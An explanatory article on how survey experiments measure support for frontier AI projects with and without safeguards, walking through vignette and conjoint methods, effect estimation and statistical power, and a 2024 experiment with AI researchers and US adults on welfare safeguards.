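# Public support for frontier AI projects with and without stated safeguards: what survey experiments show

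## What do these experiments measure, and why not simply run a poll?

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a randomly chosen version of a question or description. Researchers use these experiments to find out what makes people accept or reject artificial intelligence (AI). In a small share of this work, researchers describe an AI project, vary what respondents learn about its safeguards, and ask whether they support the project.

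Someone with no connection to the AI industry might open an online survey, read about a technology company and its largest, most advanced AI model, and then say whether they support or oppose the project. A frontier AI project is one that builds a model at or near the most capable level of its time, and the developer is the company or other body that builds it. The respondent has probably never thought about frontier AI projects or their developers, and will spend perhaps a minute on the answer.

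That answer may depend on what the description includes about safeguards. A safeguard is a measure meant to make some harm less likely, and safeguards differ in whom they protect. Human-safety safeguards protect people, for example by testing a model before release to see whether it would help someone build a weapon. Welfare safeguards protect the AI system itself from negative or painful experiences. They make sense only if the system might have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. Someone who badly wants protection from AI may find welfare safeguards absurd, or may take them as a sign that the company is building something it should leave alone. The distinction matters here because the closest test so far, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), used welfare safeguards. The survey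 was conducted in May 2024 with US adults and AI researchers.

### What a plain poll leaves out

In the same survey, Dreksler and colleagues also asked people directly whether they agreed that developers should now implement safeguards against the harms and risks of AI systems with subjective experience. Among the US adults, 85% agreed, as did 68% of the AI researchers (people who had published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not work at frontier developers). But as the paper notes, the statement didn't specify what the risks were or who might suffer them. Someone worried about AI systems causing harm and someone worried about the systems being harmed could both agree with the statement while meaning different things.

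Better wording could make the statement less vague, but respondents could still agree without giving anything up, because it mentions no delay, no expense and no rival company that skips the precaution. Polls on human-safety safeguards have the same weakness. In one from October 2023, 76% of UK adults and 73% of US adults supported having independent experts test powerful AI, while 6% and 7% disagreed. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) include that poll in their review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, and caution that surveys tend not to present the trade-offs that policies involve. Results this lopsided do indicate that a politician who campaigned against testing would have a hard time, but they don't measure how much testing matters to people when it competes with something else they want.

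Respondents may also have no view to report, and polling on an AI pause is a good example. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults about an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. After adjusting the answers statistically to match the US population, it estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, with 20% neutral and 4% who did not know. The polling company YouGov had recently tried three wordings of a similar question and found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed.

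Rethink Priorities' report suggests that its poll may have found lower support for a pause than YouGov's because it tried to make its question more neutral. The question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one of YouGov's wordings gave a figure of more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities also briefly described the opposing view of other technology leaders. But one of YouGov's wordings also included a statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents still favoured a pause. The two polls also differed in their respondents and dates, so the gap could have come from any of these differences.

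On another question, a Monmouth University poll from early 2023 found that only 9% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities later put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and had offered fewer levels of good and harm to choose from. Again, nobody can say which of these differences caused the gap, although it is hard to believe that so many Americans changed their minds in a few months.

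Rethink Priorities called its results preliminary and wanted further work to make sure that such questions bring out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". A pseudo-opinion is an answer that a respondent with no prior view makes up on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that companies use to train AI models, reviews the classic research on this problem. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart had very little relation to each other. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Even sophisticated respondents, such as AI researchers asked whether a machine can suffer,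 may lack a stable opinion on a matter they have never considered.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked a representative sample of US adults how much they supported or opposed the development of AI. According to *Support for AI Development* (2024), 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. More than a third therefore took no side, even though the question was about as broad as it could be. That share may well be smaller now that chatbots are household products, but a question about safeguards inside a particular company is also much less familiar than the one Zhang and Dafoe asked.

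The pause poll is still informative. Pure pseudo-opinions don't correlate with related attitudes, but in Rethink Priorities' data, people who expected more harm from AI, or worried about it more, were also more likely to support a pause. The direction of opinion therefore looks real, but the opinion looks weakly held. A pause could get majority support even though the same poll estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

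### Letting chance choose the wording

An experiment solves part of this problem by testing the different wordings within one survey and randomly assigning each respondent to one of them. Because the assignment ignores age, politics, mood and knowledge of AI, the groups should be alike except for chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. The pause polls differed in sample and date as well as wording, whereas random assignment within one survey keeps the sample and date the same.

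Each respondent in a survey experiment reads one description of a project and judges that project, without having to say whether safeguards are a good thing. Most won't know that other respondents are reading about a project with different safeguards, or with none.

Researchers call each version an arm. The control arm leaves safeguards out of the description altogether, and it is more useful than it might seem. Suppose an experiment had only two arms, one with safeguards and one that states there are none, and the first project came out well ahead. Perhaps the safeguards reassured people. Perhaps their stated absence alarmed people who would otherwise never have thought about it. A control arm helps to tell reassurance from alarm, because it gives the level of support when nobody has brought the subject up. (It does not give support in the absence of safeguards. A trusting respondent will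 assume that the company has some, a cynic will assume that it has none, and the control arm averages over both.)

Respondents rate their support on a scale, and researchers compare the average score in each arm. The 2024 experiment used a five-point scale: −2 for strong opposition, −1 for milder opposition, 0 for neutral, +1 for milder support and +2 for strong support. Respondents could also say they did not know, which kept people with no view separate from those with a neutral one. An average near zero can mean that most respondents were neutral or that they were evenly split between strong support and strong opposition.

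Random assignment spreads people with pseudo-opinions about evenly across the arms, so their presence can't be mistaken for an effect of the safeguards, but it doesn't remove the pseudo-opinions. A person with no prior view may rely heavily on the description they read. Adding a sentence about safeguards may therefore change their answer a lot, and that answer may be a poor guide to what they would think next month. Dreksler and colleagues list limited prior reflection among the reasons why answers to their survey may be unstable.

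These experiments are good at measuring how support differs between versions of a project, but much less good at measuring the overall level of support. A score of +0.5 for an invented project does not show that Americans mildly favour the projects real companies are running. A repeated poll with fixed questions is better for measuring the state of opinion or how it changes over the years, but it is worse at showing what causes those opinions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a US survey with questions abstract enough to make sense for decades, acknowledges that its data reveal little about causes and that the researchers did not systematically vary how they framed the questions.

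### Vignettes and conjoints

Two designs account for most of the evidence on AI. In a vignette experiment, respondents read one of several versions of a short scenario and then judge it. Shortened and reworded, the 2024 item looked like this:

> Your company's largest AI model may have subjective experience. The company has [*or:* does not have] safeguards that make painful experiences less likely for it.
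> Do you support or oppose the project?

The control arm read only the first sentence. The full text placed respondents in 2034 as employees of the company, which illustrates one reason to use vignettes: they let people judge a situation that doesn't exist yet. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette study of parenting, also lists this as one of the method's advantages.

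In a conjoint experiment several features of each option vary at random, and respondents choose between the options or rate them. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the standard vocabulary: each option is a profile, its features are attributes, and the values that an attribute can take are its levels. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed respondents pairs of proposals for regulating AI, such as:

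Under Proposal 1, government authorities would develop national rules to strengthen people's safety. Under Proposal 2, technology firms would develop international rules to strengthen innovation.

Each of their respondents went through nine such pairs, picked one proposal from each, and also rated both on a seven-point scale.

Conjoint analysis grew out of mathematical psychology in the 1960s. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* that it became popular in marketing because having customers judge a hotel on paper is much easier than building one. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013) made the case for using it in political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. They objected that classical survey experiments can't identify which part of a multi-part description influenced respondents. For example, if respondents prefer an AI project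 with safeguards, an outside auditor and government backing to one with none of these, the auditor may account for the entire preference. A conjoint experiment varies each feature separately, so it can estimate an effect for each.

The forced choice also partly fixes a problem with polls, where respondents can agree with one statement after another without giving anything up. A respondent who wants safety first and prefers national rules may see a pair in which each proposal offers only one of the two, and must then decide which matters more. The ratings don't require this decision, since a respondent can give both proposals top marks.

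The line between the designs is not always obvious from a study's own labels. The questionnaire behind the 2024 experiment tags its item "conjoint", but only the information about safeguards changes between versions, which makes it a vignette experiment. (That respondents saw one project at a time would not settle the matter, because conjoint experiments with a single profile also exist.)

### Support, demand for regulation and trust

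Support for a project is how strongly someone thinks the project, as described, should or should not go ahead. Demand for regulation is the wish for someone outside the company to set and enforce rules. Trust in a developer is the expectation that the company will behave competently and honestly, even when nobody is checking. Headline writers constantly confuse the three because they often sound like degrees of the same enthusiasm or fear.

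Support for a project, trust in the company running it, and demand for outside oversight are separate attitudes, and a single question would miss how people combine them. One person might think a project is worth having but distrust the company and want inspectors. Another might think the company is honest but oppose the project because nobody should build such a system. In Rethink Priorities' sample, an estimated 48% expected more good than harm from AI, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate it much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, so at least about 18% must have held both views.

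Demand for regulation is also a poor guide to trust. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They found no significant association with trust in technology firms or in government after controlling for other characteristics, such as how risky people thought AI was. A sample that large would very likely have detected a strong link. People can also want rules without trusting those who would make them. In a YouGov poll of UK adults from May 2023, cited in a review of AI polling by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively.

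Support in a safeguards experiment is a poor measure of trust in the developer, because the researchers present the safeguards to respondents as fact. Outside the survey, respondents would usually hear about the safeguards from the developer and would have to decide whether to believe it.

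## How does a vignette or conjoint experiment turn answers into an effect?

A vignette experiment leaves researchers with a list of scores for each arm, and the simplest way to compare two arms is to subtract one average from the other. Suppose that respondents who read that the company has safeguards average +0.4 on the support scale, and that respondents in the control arm average +0.1. The estimated effect of the sentence about safeguards is then 0.3 points. Statisticians call this the difference in means:

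$$\hat{d} = \bar{Y}_{\text{safeguards}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Because chance assigned the versions, this difference is the effect of the sentence plus what EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, calls random noise. The standard error measures the noise, meaning how far the difference would typically move if researchers repeated the survey with new people:

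$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{safeguards}}^2}{n_{\text{safeguards}}} + \frac{s_{\text{control}}^2}{n_{\text{control}}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of respondents in an arm and *s* is the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical answer and the average. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and 250 people in each arm, the standard error is 0.107. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.09 to 0.51. So the safeguards probably raised support, but the rise could be anywhere from barely noticeable to about half a point.

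To compare results across surveys with different answer scales, researchers often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation. The standardised effect here is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, and by a common convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Standardised effects can mislead when answers vary much more in one sample than in another. If AI researchers' answers had a standard deviation of only 0.9, the same 0.3-point shift would give a standardised effect of 0.33, and they would look more responsive to safeguards than the public even though both averages had moved by the same amount.

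An average also conceals who moved. Support rises by 0.3 points if 30% of people move up one step and everyone else stays put. It also rises by 0.3 if 7.5% of people swing from strong opposition to strong support. A politician would care about the difference, and only the full distribution of answers can reveal it. (The "don't know" answers need a look as well. They have no score, so they drop out of the average, and if one version of the text leaves more people unsure, the people who remain in the two arms are no longer quite comparable.)

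### How many respondents does it take?

Statistical power is the probability that a survey will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually plan for 80%.

An estimate passes the usual test of significance when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all surveys would miss it through bad luck. For 80% of them to find it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in total. An effect of 0.3 points therefore calls for a standard error of 0.3 / 2.8, or 0.107. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the number of people per arm is

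$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.2^2 \times 2.8^2}{0.3^2} \approx 250$$

The effect is squared in the formula, so halving it to 0.15 quadruples the number of people needed to about 1,000 per arm. An experiment with three arms needs 750 people to detect a difference of 0.3 points between any two of them. It also involves three comparisons, so if the safeguards made no difference, at least one comparison would still look significant in about 12% of surveys.

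Small experiments can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. With 50 people per arm, the standard error is 0.24, so only an estimate above 0.47 counts as a significant increase. If the true effect is 0.3, most surveys of this size will fail to detect it, and those that find a significant increase in support will overstate it by at least half.

Comparing an effect between two groups takes many more respondents than measuring a single effect. Suppose a survey experiment tests whether safeguards sway the public more than they sway AI researchers. The analysis has to estimate the effect of safeguards in each group and then the difference between the two effects, which combines the noise from four averages. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 500 people in each of the four cells, or 2,000 altogether, compared with 500 for a single effect of that size.

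Even that is optimistic, because a gap between two effects is usually smaller than the effects themselves. If safeguards raise support by 0.3 among the public and by 0.15 among AI researchers, the gap is 0.15, and detecting it takes about 8,000 people. AI researchers are also hard to recruit. With only 100 researchers per arm, the standard error of the effect among them is 0.17, and surveying more of the public does not reduce it. Even with an unlimited public sample, such a study could reliably detect only gaps of nearly half a point or more.

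To show that an effect differs between two groups, a study has to test the difference itself. People often mistakenly infer a difference because the effect is significant in only one group. Suppose the effects are 0.3 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.107. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.15, which is not significant.

### Several features at once

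A vignette experiment can isolate the effect of one feature by changing only that feature. In an example Hainmueller and colleagues describe, respondents read about either "low" or "high" skilled immigrants, and the rest of the question stayed the same. But this design tests one feature per survey, and people may react differently to a fact when it is the only one they are given.

A conjoint experiment gets round both problems. Here is an invented one. Three hundred respondents each see five pairs of AI projects and pick one project from each pair. The projects vary in three ways:

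- The developer is a technology company, a university or a government laboratory.
- The safeguards are either outside testing before release, to protect people from dangerous uses of the model, or none.
- The purpose is either finding new medicines or planning military operations.

There are 12 possible projects, and a computer draws each feature at random with equal chances. The respondents see 3,000 projects in total and choose 1,500 of them.

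| Feature (invented data) | Times shown | Times chosen | Marginal mean | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,500 | 630 | 42% | baseline |
| Outside testing | 1,500 | 870 | 58% | +16 points |
| Technology company | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | baseline |
| University | 1,000 | 510 | 51% | +6 points |
| Government laboratory | 1,000 | 540 | 54% | +9 points |
| Military planning | 1,500 | 615 | 41% | baseline |
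| New medicines | 1,500 | 885 | 59% | +18 points |

The marginal mean is the share of projects with a given feature that respondents chose. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in that share when the feature replaces a baseline chosen by the researcher. For outside testing, the AMCE is 58% minus 42%, or 16 percentage points. This is again a difference in means, but what it estimates needs a more careful definition.

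Let $Y_i(s, x, r)$ equal 1 if respondent *i* would choose a project with safeguards *s* and other features *x* over a rival project *r*, and 0 if the respondent would choose the rival. Then the AMCE of outside testing is

$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\,Y_i(\text{testing}, x, r) - Y_i(\text{none}, x, r)\,\right]$$

*E* is the average over the respondents in the population and all combinations of *x* and *r*. Hainmueller and colleagues explain it as an imaginary procedure. For one project and one rival, a researcher would work out how much more likely people are to choose the project if it has the feature than if it lacks it. The researcher would do the same for every other combination of project and rival, then average the results. Nobody can observe the same person making the same choice both with and without testing, but because of randomisation, the subtraction in the table gives the right answer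 on average.

A conjoint experiment can also estimate an effect from little data. Hainmueller and colleagues varied eight features of US presidential candidates, which made 186,624 possible candidates, and had only 311 respondents, so almost no candidate could have appeared twice. They could still estimate, for example, that being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.

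When exactly one project in a pair has testing, respondents in the invented data choose it 66% of the time. The marginal mean for projects with testing is lower, at 58%, because in half of the pairs both projects have testing or both lack it, and those pairs pull the marginal means towards 50%. An AMCE of 16 points is therefore easy to misread as meaning that 58% of respondents prefer a project with testing to one without. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2022) reports that applied researchers have confused these quantities.

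The AMCE also depends on the mix of projects it averages over. Suppose that testing adds 26 points to a military project and 6 points to a medical one. The AMCE is 16 because the computer made half of the projects military. If only one project in ten were military, and the mix of rival projects stayed the same, it would be 8. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to, but they acknowledge that a researcher could choose weights to exaggerate a result. Researchers can also report the 20-point gap directly, as an interaction, which here would be far more informative than the average.

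### What has to be true for this to work

Hainmueller and colleagues' method rests on three assumptions.

The computer must assign the features at random, and every combination under study must have some chance of appearing. Researchers sometimes exclude combinations that make no sense. In a companion experiment on immigration, respondents never saw a doctor without a college education, so the estimated effect of having little education applies only to immigrants in less skilled jobs. Similarly, if an AI study never paired universities with planning military operations, its estimated effect for universities would not apply to that use.

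The method also assumes no carry-over between tasks, meaning that a respondent would make the same choice in a given pair whatever the other pairs contained. In the immigration experiment, each respondent judged five pairs, and Hainmueller and colleagues checked this assumption by estimating the effects separately for each of the five tasks. Needing an interpreter, rather than speaking fluent English, lowered an immigrant's chance of being chosen by 13 to 19 percentage points, depending on the task. The overall estimate was 16 points, and the differences between tasks were not statistically significant in a formal test.

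That is reassuring for a familiar attribute like language skills, but safeguards on AI projects may be different. A respondent who has never thought about outside testing learns from the first pair that some projects have it, and may see its absence as negligent by the second. This makes it hard for a conjoint experiment to reproduce the control arm of a vignette, which doesn't mention safeguards. Analysing only the first pair avoids carry-over from earlier pairs, but would discard four-fifths of the data in the invented study.

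Finally, the order of the profiles must not matter. Respondents should choose the same project whether it appears on the left or the right, which researchers can test by estimating the effects separately for each side of the screen. The order of the features within a profile could matter too, so Hainmueller and colleagues shuffled it between respondents but kept it the same for each person. Feature order is more of a concern when the list is longer. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, a paper on software for conjoint surveys, Brauner (2026) warns that respondents may attend to one or two prominent features and ignore the rest, and that fatigue rises sharply beyond six features.

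Even when all three assumptions hold, the standard errors must account for the fact that answers about the 3,000 projects in the invented study are not independent. Choosing one project in a pair means rejecting the other, and someone who values testing in one pair will probably value it in the next. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering the standard errors by respondent, which allows for any pattern of correlation among one person's answers.

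Researchers can calculate AMCEs from ratings as well as choices, and the two sometimes give different results. In the candidate experiment, respondents rated candidates who earned $5.1 million a year slightly lower than those who earned $32,000, but chose them about as often. Ratings can also measure overall support, which forced choices can't. A person who opposes every project still has to pick one from each pair, so a public that opposes the projects could make the same choices as one that supports them.

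### Comparing groups

An AMCE is always relative to a baseline, which complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose half of the invented respondents are over 50 and half are younger, with these marginal means for the three developers:

| Developer (invented data) | Over 50 | Younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| University | 53% | 49% | +4 points |
| Government laboratory | 57% | 51% | +6 points |

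The difference between age groups can change with the baseline, even though the answers are the same. With the technology company as the baseline, the AMCE of a university is +13 points among the older respondents and −1 among the younger, which makes older people look far keener on universities. With the government laboratory as the baseline, the AMCEs are −4 and −2, which makes older people look slightly less keen. Most of the 14-point difference in the first comparison came from older people's dislike of technology companies rather than their views of universities.

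Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, show using published studies that the choice of baseline can give differences between groups an arbitrary sign, size and significance. They recommend comparing marginal means, which need no baseline. In the invented data, older respondents chose university projects 53% of the time and younger respondents 49%, a gap of 4 points. The paper also suggests an omnibus F-test, which checks whether the groups' preferences differ anywhere before the researcher interprets individual gaps.

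AMCEs can measure the effect of a feature within one group, but a difference between two groups' AMCEs does not show that one group likes the feature more than the other. Lundgren and Tallberg use marginal means throughout their conjoint study of AI regulation, including when they compare countries and people with different views of AI risk.

### How many people, or how strongly?

The average support score in a vignette can rise because many people moved a little or because a few people moved a lot. The AMCE has the same ambiguity, and political scientists have argued about how much it matters. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that their colleagues often interpret conjoint results as majority preferences. They show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when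 every respondent is individually rational.

The 12 invented projects can illustrate this with a different set of respondents. Suppose 60% of people choose first by a project's purpose, then by its developer, and prefer outside testing only when projects tie on both. The other 40% are convinced that testing lets foreign rivals take the lead, and they reject it regardless of a project's other features.

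For the majority, testing only matters when both projects have the same purpose and the same developer, which happens in one pair out of six. In those pairs, adding testing to a project raises its chance of selection by 50 points: it turns a certain defeat into a coin toss if the rival has testing, and a coin toss into a certain win if the rival doesn't. Averaged over all pairs, that is a gain of about 8 points. For the minority, testing matters in every pair, and adding it costs a project 50 points. The AMCE is therefore

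$$0.6 \times 8.3 - 0.4 \times 50 \approx -15 \text{ points}$$

Outside testing therefore has a large negative AMCE even though 60% of the population would choose it if all else were equal. It would be wrong to conclude from the AMCE that most people oppose testing.

Bansak and colleagues, three of whom introduced the AMCE, accept that it does not measure a majority preference. They point out that the same is true of any average effect, and argue that the AMCE should reflect how strongly people feel, because real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. Their example is handedness. Most voters are right-handed, and perhaps most would choose a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one. The AMCE would still be close to zero, which they consider correct because this preference would have almost no influence on an election.

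They also prove that the AMCE equals a feature's average effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the voters' preferences. In the invented example, if people voted between randomly matched projects, adding testing to one of them would lower its vote share by 15 points on average. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on elections and found that vote shares, or their equivalent for individual voters, were by far the most common outcome researchers wanted to explain. They add that a typical conjoint experiment can't estimate what fraction of people prefer a feature, because each respondent makes too few choices.

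Their defence is convincing for elections, but nobody votes on AI projects, and it is sensible to ask whether most people want safeguards. Despite the weaknesses of polls, a direct question is a better way to find out, because an AMCE does not measure majority support. The AMCE is better suited to showing how much safeguards affect support when people are also considering who is building a system and what for. A poll could correctly find a large majority for testing even if a conjoint experiment correctly found a tiny AMCE.

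### What else the word "safeguards" conveys

Because respondents are randomly assigned to arms, we know the wording caused the difference between two arms, but people may have been responding to a different part of the wording than the one the researcher had in mind.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examine this problem. Their main example is a survey that asks whether to attack a country that is developing nuclear weapons, and describes the country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Respondents who read that it is a democracy also become more likely to imagine it in Europe. If they are then more reluctant to attack, the reason may be democracy or it may be Europe. Information equivalence is the assumption that this doesn't happen. If *Z* is the version of the text and $B_i$ stands for what respondent *i* believes about everything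 in the background, it requires that

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

Dafoe and colleagues expect violations to be common because they model respondents as Bayesians, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and have a realistic idea of which things go together. Suppose someone thinks that half of all AI companies are careful, and that 80% of the careful companies have safeguards but only 30% of the careless ones do. Reading that a company has safeguards raises the probability they give to its being careful from 50% to 73%, and reading that it has none lowers it to 22%. A researcher who meant to change one fact about the project has also changed what the respondent believes about the company. Some of the extra support may therefore come from the belief that the company is careful, which other signs of care would also have encouraged.

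Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A company that wants to know how people will react to an announcement about safeguards should include whatever they infer from it, because people will make similar inferences outside the survey. But if the question is whether people value the protection itself, those inferences confound the estimate. Dafoe and colleagues warn that when information equivalence fails, the measured effect need not be related to the effect of the belief the researcher wanted to study, and may even have the opposite sign.

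Researchers can check for the problem with placebo tests, which ask about background facts that the stated feature could not have caused. An AI survey might ask respondents to guess whether the company had been fined for breaking the law before the project began. New safeguards could not have affected earlier fines, so if answers differ between the arms, respondents are drawing wider conclusions about the company. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the issue in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

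Dafoe and colleagues also tested three remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Specifying background details worked for those details and for others closely related to them. For instance, an AI vignette could state in every arm that the company has a good safety record, but respondents might still infer from the safeguards that its model is unusually dangerous. The most effective remedy was to explain in the vignette why the feature arose more or less by chance. A vignette could say that a regulator had drawn lots and ordered half of all AI companies to install the same safeguards, so having them would reveal nothing about a company's character. Dafoe and colleagues caution that this design raises other issues. In this example, respondents' opinions about regulators could affect their answers.

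Conjoint experiments specify several details at once, which leaves respondents less to guess. Hainmueller and colleagues note that earlier findings about immigrants' countries of origin may have reflected assumptions about their education or legal status. When the researchers stated education, language skills and occupation in their own experiment, most differences between countries were small and statistically insignificant. But respondents who are told an AI project's developer and purpose can still guess how competent its managers are.

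Mentioning welfare safeguards may make subjective experience in an AI system seem likely, even if the vignette says only that it is possible. A respondent may reason that a company wouldn't protect a system from painful experiences unless it had grounds to think the system could have them. That respondent could approve of the safeguards and still oppose the project more strongly after reading about them. To detect this, researchers would have to ask respondents in each arm how likely they think it is that the system can suffer.

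## What happened when people were told that an AI project had safeguards, or had none?

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and US adults to imagine working for a technology company whose largest AI model might have subjective experience. Some respondents also read that the company had welfare safeguards, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. Among the AI researchers, 56% supported the project when they read that it had safeguards and 22% when they read that it had none. Among US adults, the figures were 48% and 21%. Of the AI researchers who read nothing about safeguards, 54% supported the project, almost the same share as those who read that it had them.

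### Who answered, and what they read

The survey ran from 8 to 30 May. The team recruited members of the public through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas so that the sample would resemble the US population in sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. An attention check told people to give the year as 2021. Of the 838 people who started the survey, twelve gave another answer and one quit before reaching the check, leaving 825.

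To recruit AI researchers, the team collected the email addresses of people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It emailed invitations to a random 10,550 of them, and 9,407 of the emails arrived. Of the people reached, 582 (6.2%) took part and received a voucher worth about $50. Among participants, 78% worked in academia and 17.5% in industry, and PhD students were the largest group by academic position.

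The 6.2% response rate is less of a problem for comparing the arms than it would be for estimating how many AI researchers support something, because each of the 582 respondents was randomly assigned a version to read. People who answer half-hour surveys could still be more easily swayed by a sentence about safeguards than those who don't, in which case the effect among AI researchers overall would be smaller. Invitees were told only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong feelings about machine consciousness had no special reason to volunteer.

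Respondents read a vignette set in 2034 in which they have interacted with the company's largest model, talked to the engineers and researchers who work on it, done some research of their own, and come to believe that the model may have subjective experience. The control group read only this. A second group also read that the company had no safeguards or norms in place to "reduce the likelihood that the AI system has negative or painful subjective experiences", and a third group read that it did. Everyone then answered the same question: "To what extent would you support or oppose this overall project?"

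Several details of this text affect what the answers can show.

The respondent believes that the model *may* have subjective experience. The paper's summary of the experiment omits "may", which makes the scenario sound more certain than the one people judged. Still, most of them did not find the scenario far-fetched. Elsewhere in the survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median US adult gave 30%.

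The possibility of subjective experience is the same in all three arms, so the experiment can't show how much support a project gains or loses because its model might feel something. Measuring that would have required a fourth arm with an ordinary model.

Respondents also didn't learn from the text what the safeguards were, whether they worked, or what they cost. The text mentioned "norms" together with the safeguards, and a norm might be a written policy or just a habit among the engineers. If people care about one and not the other, the result mixes the two effects.

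No respondents were told that the company lacked protection for people, so the results don't show whether that would have lowered support more, less or about the same amount.

After the main questions, AI researchers took part in further experiments that the public never saw. These came too late to influence the answers to this question.

### The six averages

In total, 525 AI researchers and 768 US adults answered the question. The table shows their answers, with the two levels of support combined and the two levels of opposition combined. The averages use the support scale from −2 to +2 and exclude people who said they did not know.

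| Who answered, and what they read | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Don't know | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: no safeguards | 56% | 13% | 22% | 8% | −0.60 | −0.79 to −0.42 |
| AI researchers: nothing said | 20% | 17% | 54% | 9% | +0.52 | +0.33 to +0.72 |
| AI researchers: safeguards | 18% | 17% | 56% | 9% | +0.54 | +0.37 to +0.71 |
| US adults: no safeguards | 60% | 11% | 21% | 8% | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.54 |
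| US adults: nothing said | 34% | 14% | 42% | 10% | +0.04 | −0.13 to +0.22 |
| US adults: safeguards | 30% | 14% | 48% | 8% | +0.25 | +0.09 to +0.42 |

The cleanest comparison is between the safeguards arm and the no-safeguards arm, because those two texts differ by only a few words. Among AI researchers the gap is 0.54 − (−0.60), or 1.14 points. The formula for the standard error gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1.06^2}{153} + \frac{1.18^2}{164}} \approx 0.126$$

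so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 1.39. Answers in these two arms have a standard deviation of about 1.12, which makes the standardised effect almost exactly 1, or twice what the usual convention calls medium. For a change of a few words, that is very large.

If we compare one randomly chosen AI researcher from each of the two arms, leaving out those who said they did not know, the one who read that there were safeguards gave the higher score in 66% of such pairs, the lower score in 15%, and the same score in 19%.

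Support was 34 percentage points higher with safeguards than without, so, sampling error aside, at least a third of AI researchers would support this project only with safeguards. Most of the increase was in mild support, which rose from 18% to 41%, while strong support rose from 3% to 15%. Strong opposition fell from 24% to 4%.

Among US adults the gap is 0.95 points, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.18. Their answers are more spread out, so the standardised effect is about 0.75. Even when the company had safeguards, 30% of US adults opposed the project and 12% opposed it strongly, compared with 18% and 4% of AI researchers. A fair number of Americans evidently objected to something these safeguards don't fix.

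In the no-safeguards arm, about a fifth of each group supported a project that might be causing pain to its model with nothing in place to prevent it. The survey didn't include a question about their reasons. They may have thought the risk too remote to matter, believed that the benefits outweighed it, or not cared what happens to software.

The "don't know" answers cause little trouble, since their share stayed between 8% and 10% in every arm of both groups.

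### Did the two groups react differently?

Dreksler and colleagues analysed the scores with a two-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in answers into a part associated with the group (AI researchers or US adults), a part associated with the arm, and leftover noise. Dividing each of the first two parts by the noise gives an F statistic, which should be near 1 if that factor made no difference. F was 81.42 for the arm and 15.10 for the group, both significant at well below the 0.1% level.

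Tukey's follow-up test compares each pair of averages while limiting the overall risk of a false positive. With both groups combined, support was 1.03 points higher in the safeguards arm and 0.90 points higher in the control arm than in the no-safeguards arm. The safeguards and control arms did not differ significantly.

The same follow-up put US adults 0.29 points below AI researchers. Averaged over all three arms, the AI researchers scored +0.144 and the public −0.135. The difference between the groups is meaningful, but the opposite signs don't show that AI researchers support such projects and the public opposes them. These averages blend three different projects in roughly equal parts, and both would have been below zero if the survey had included two no-safeguards arms.

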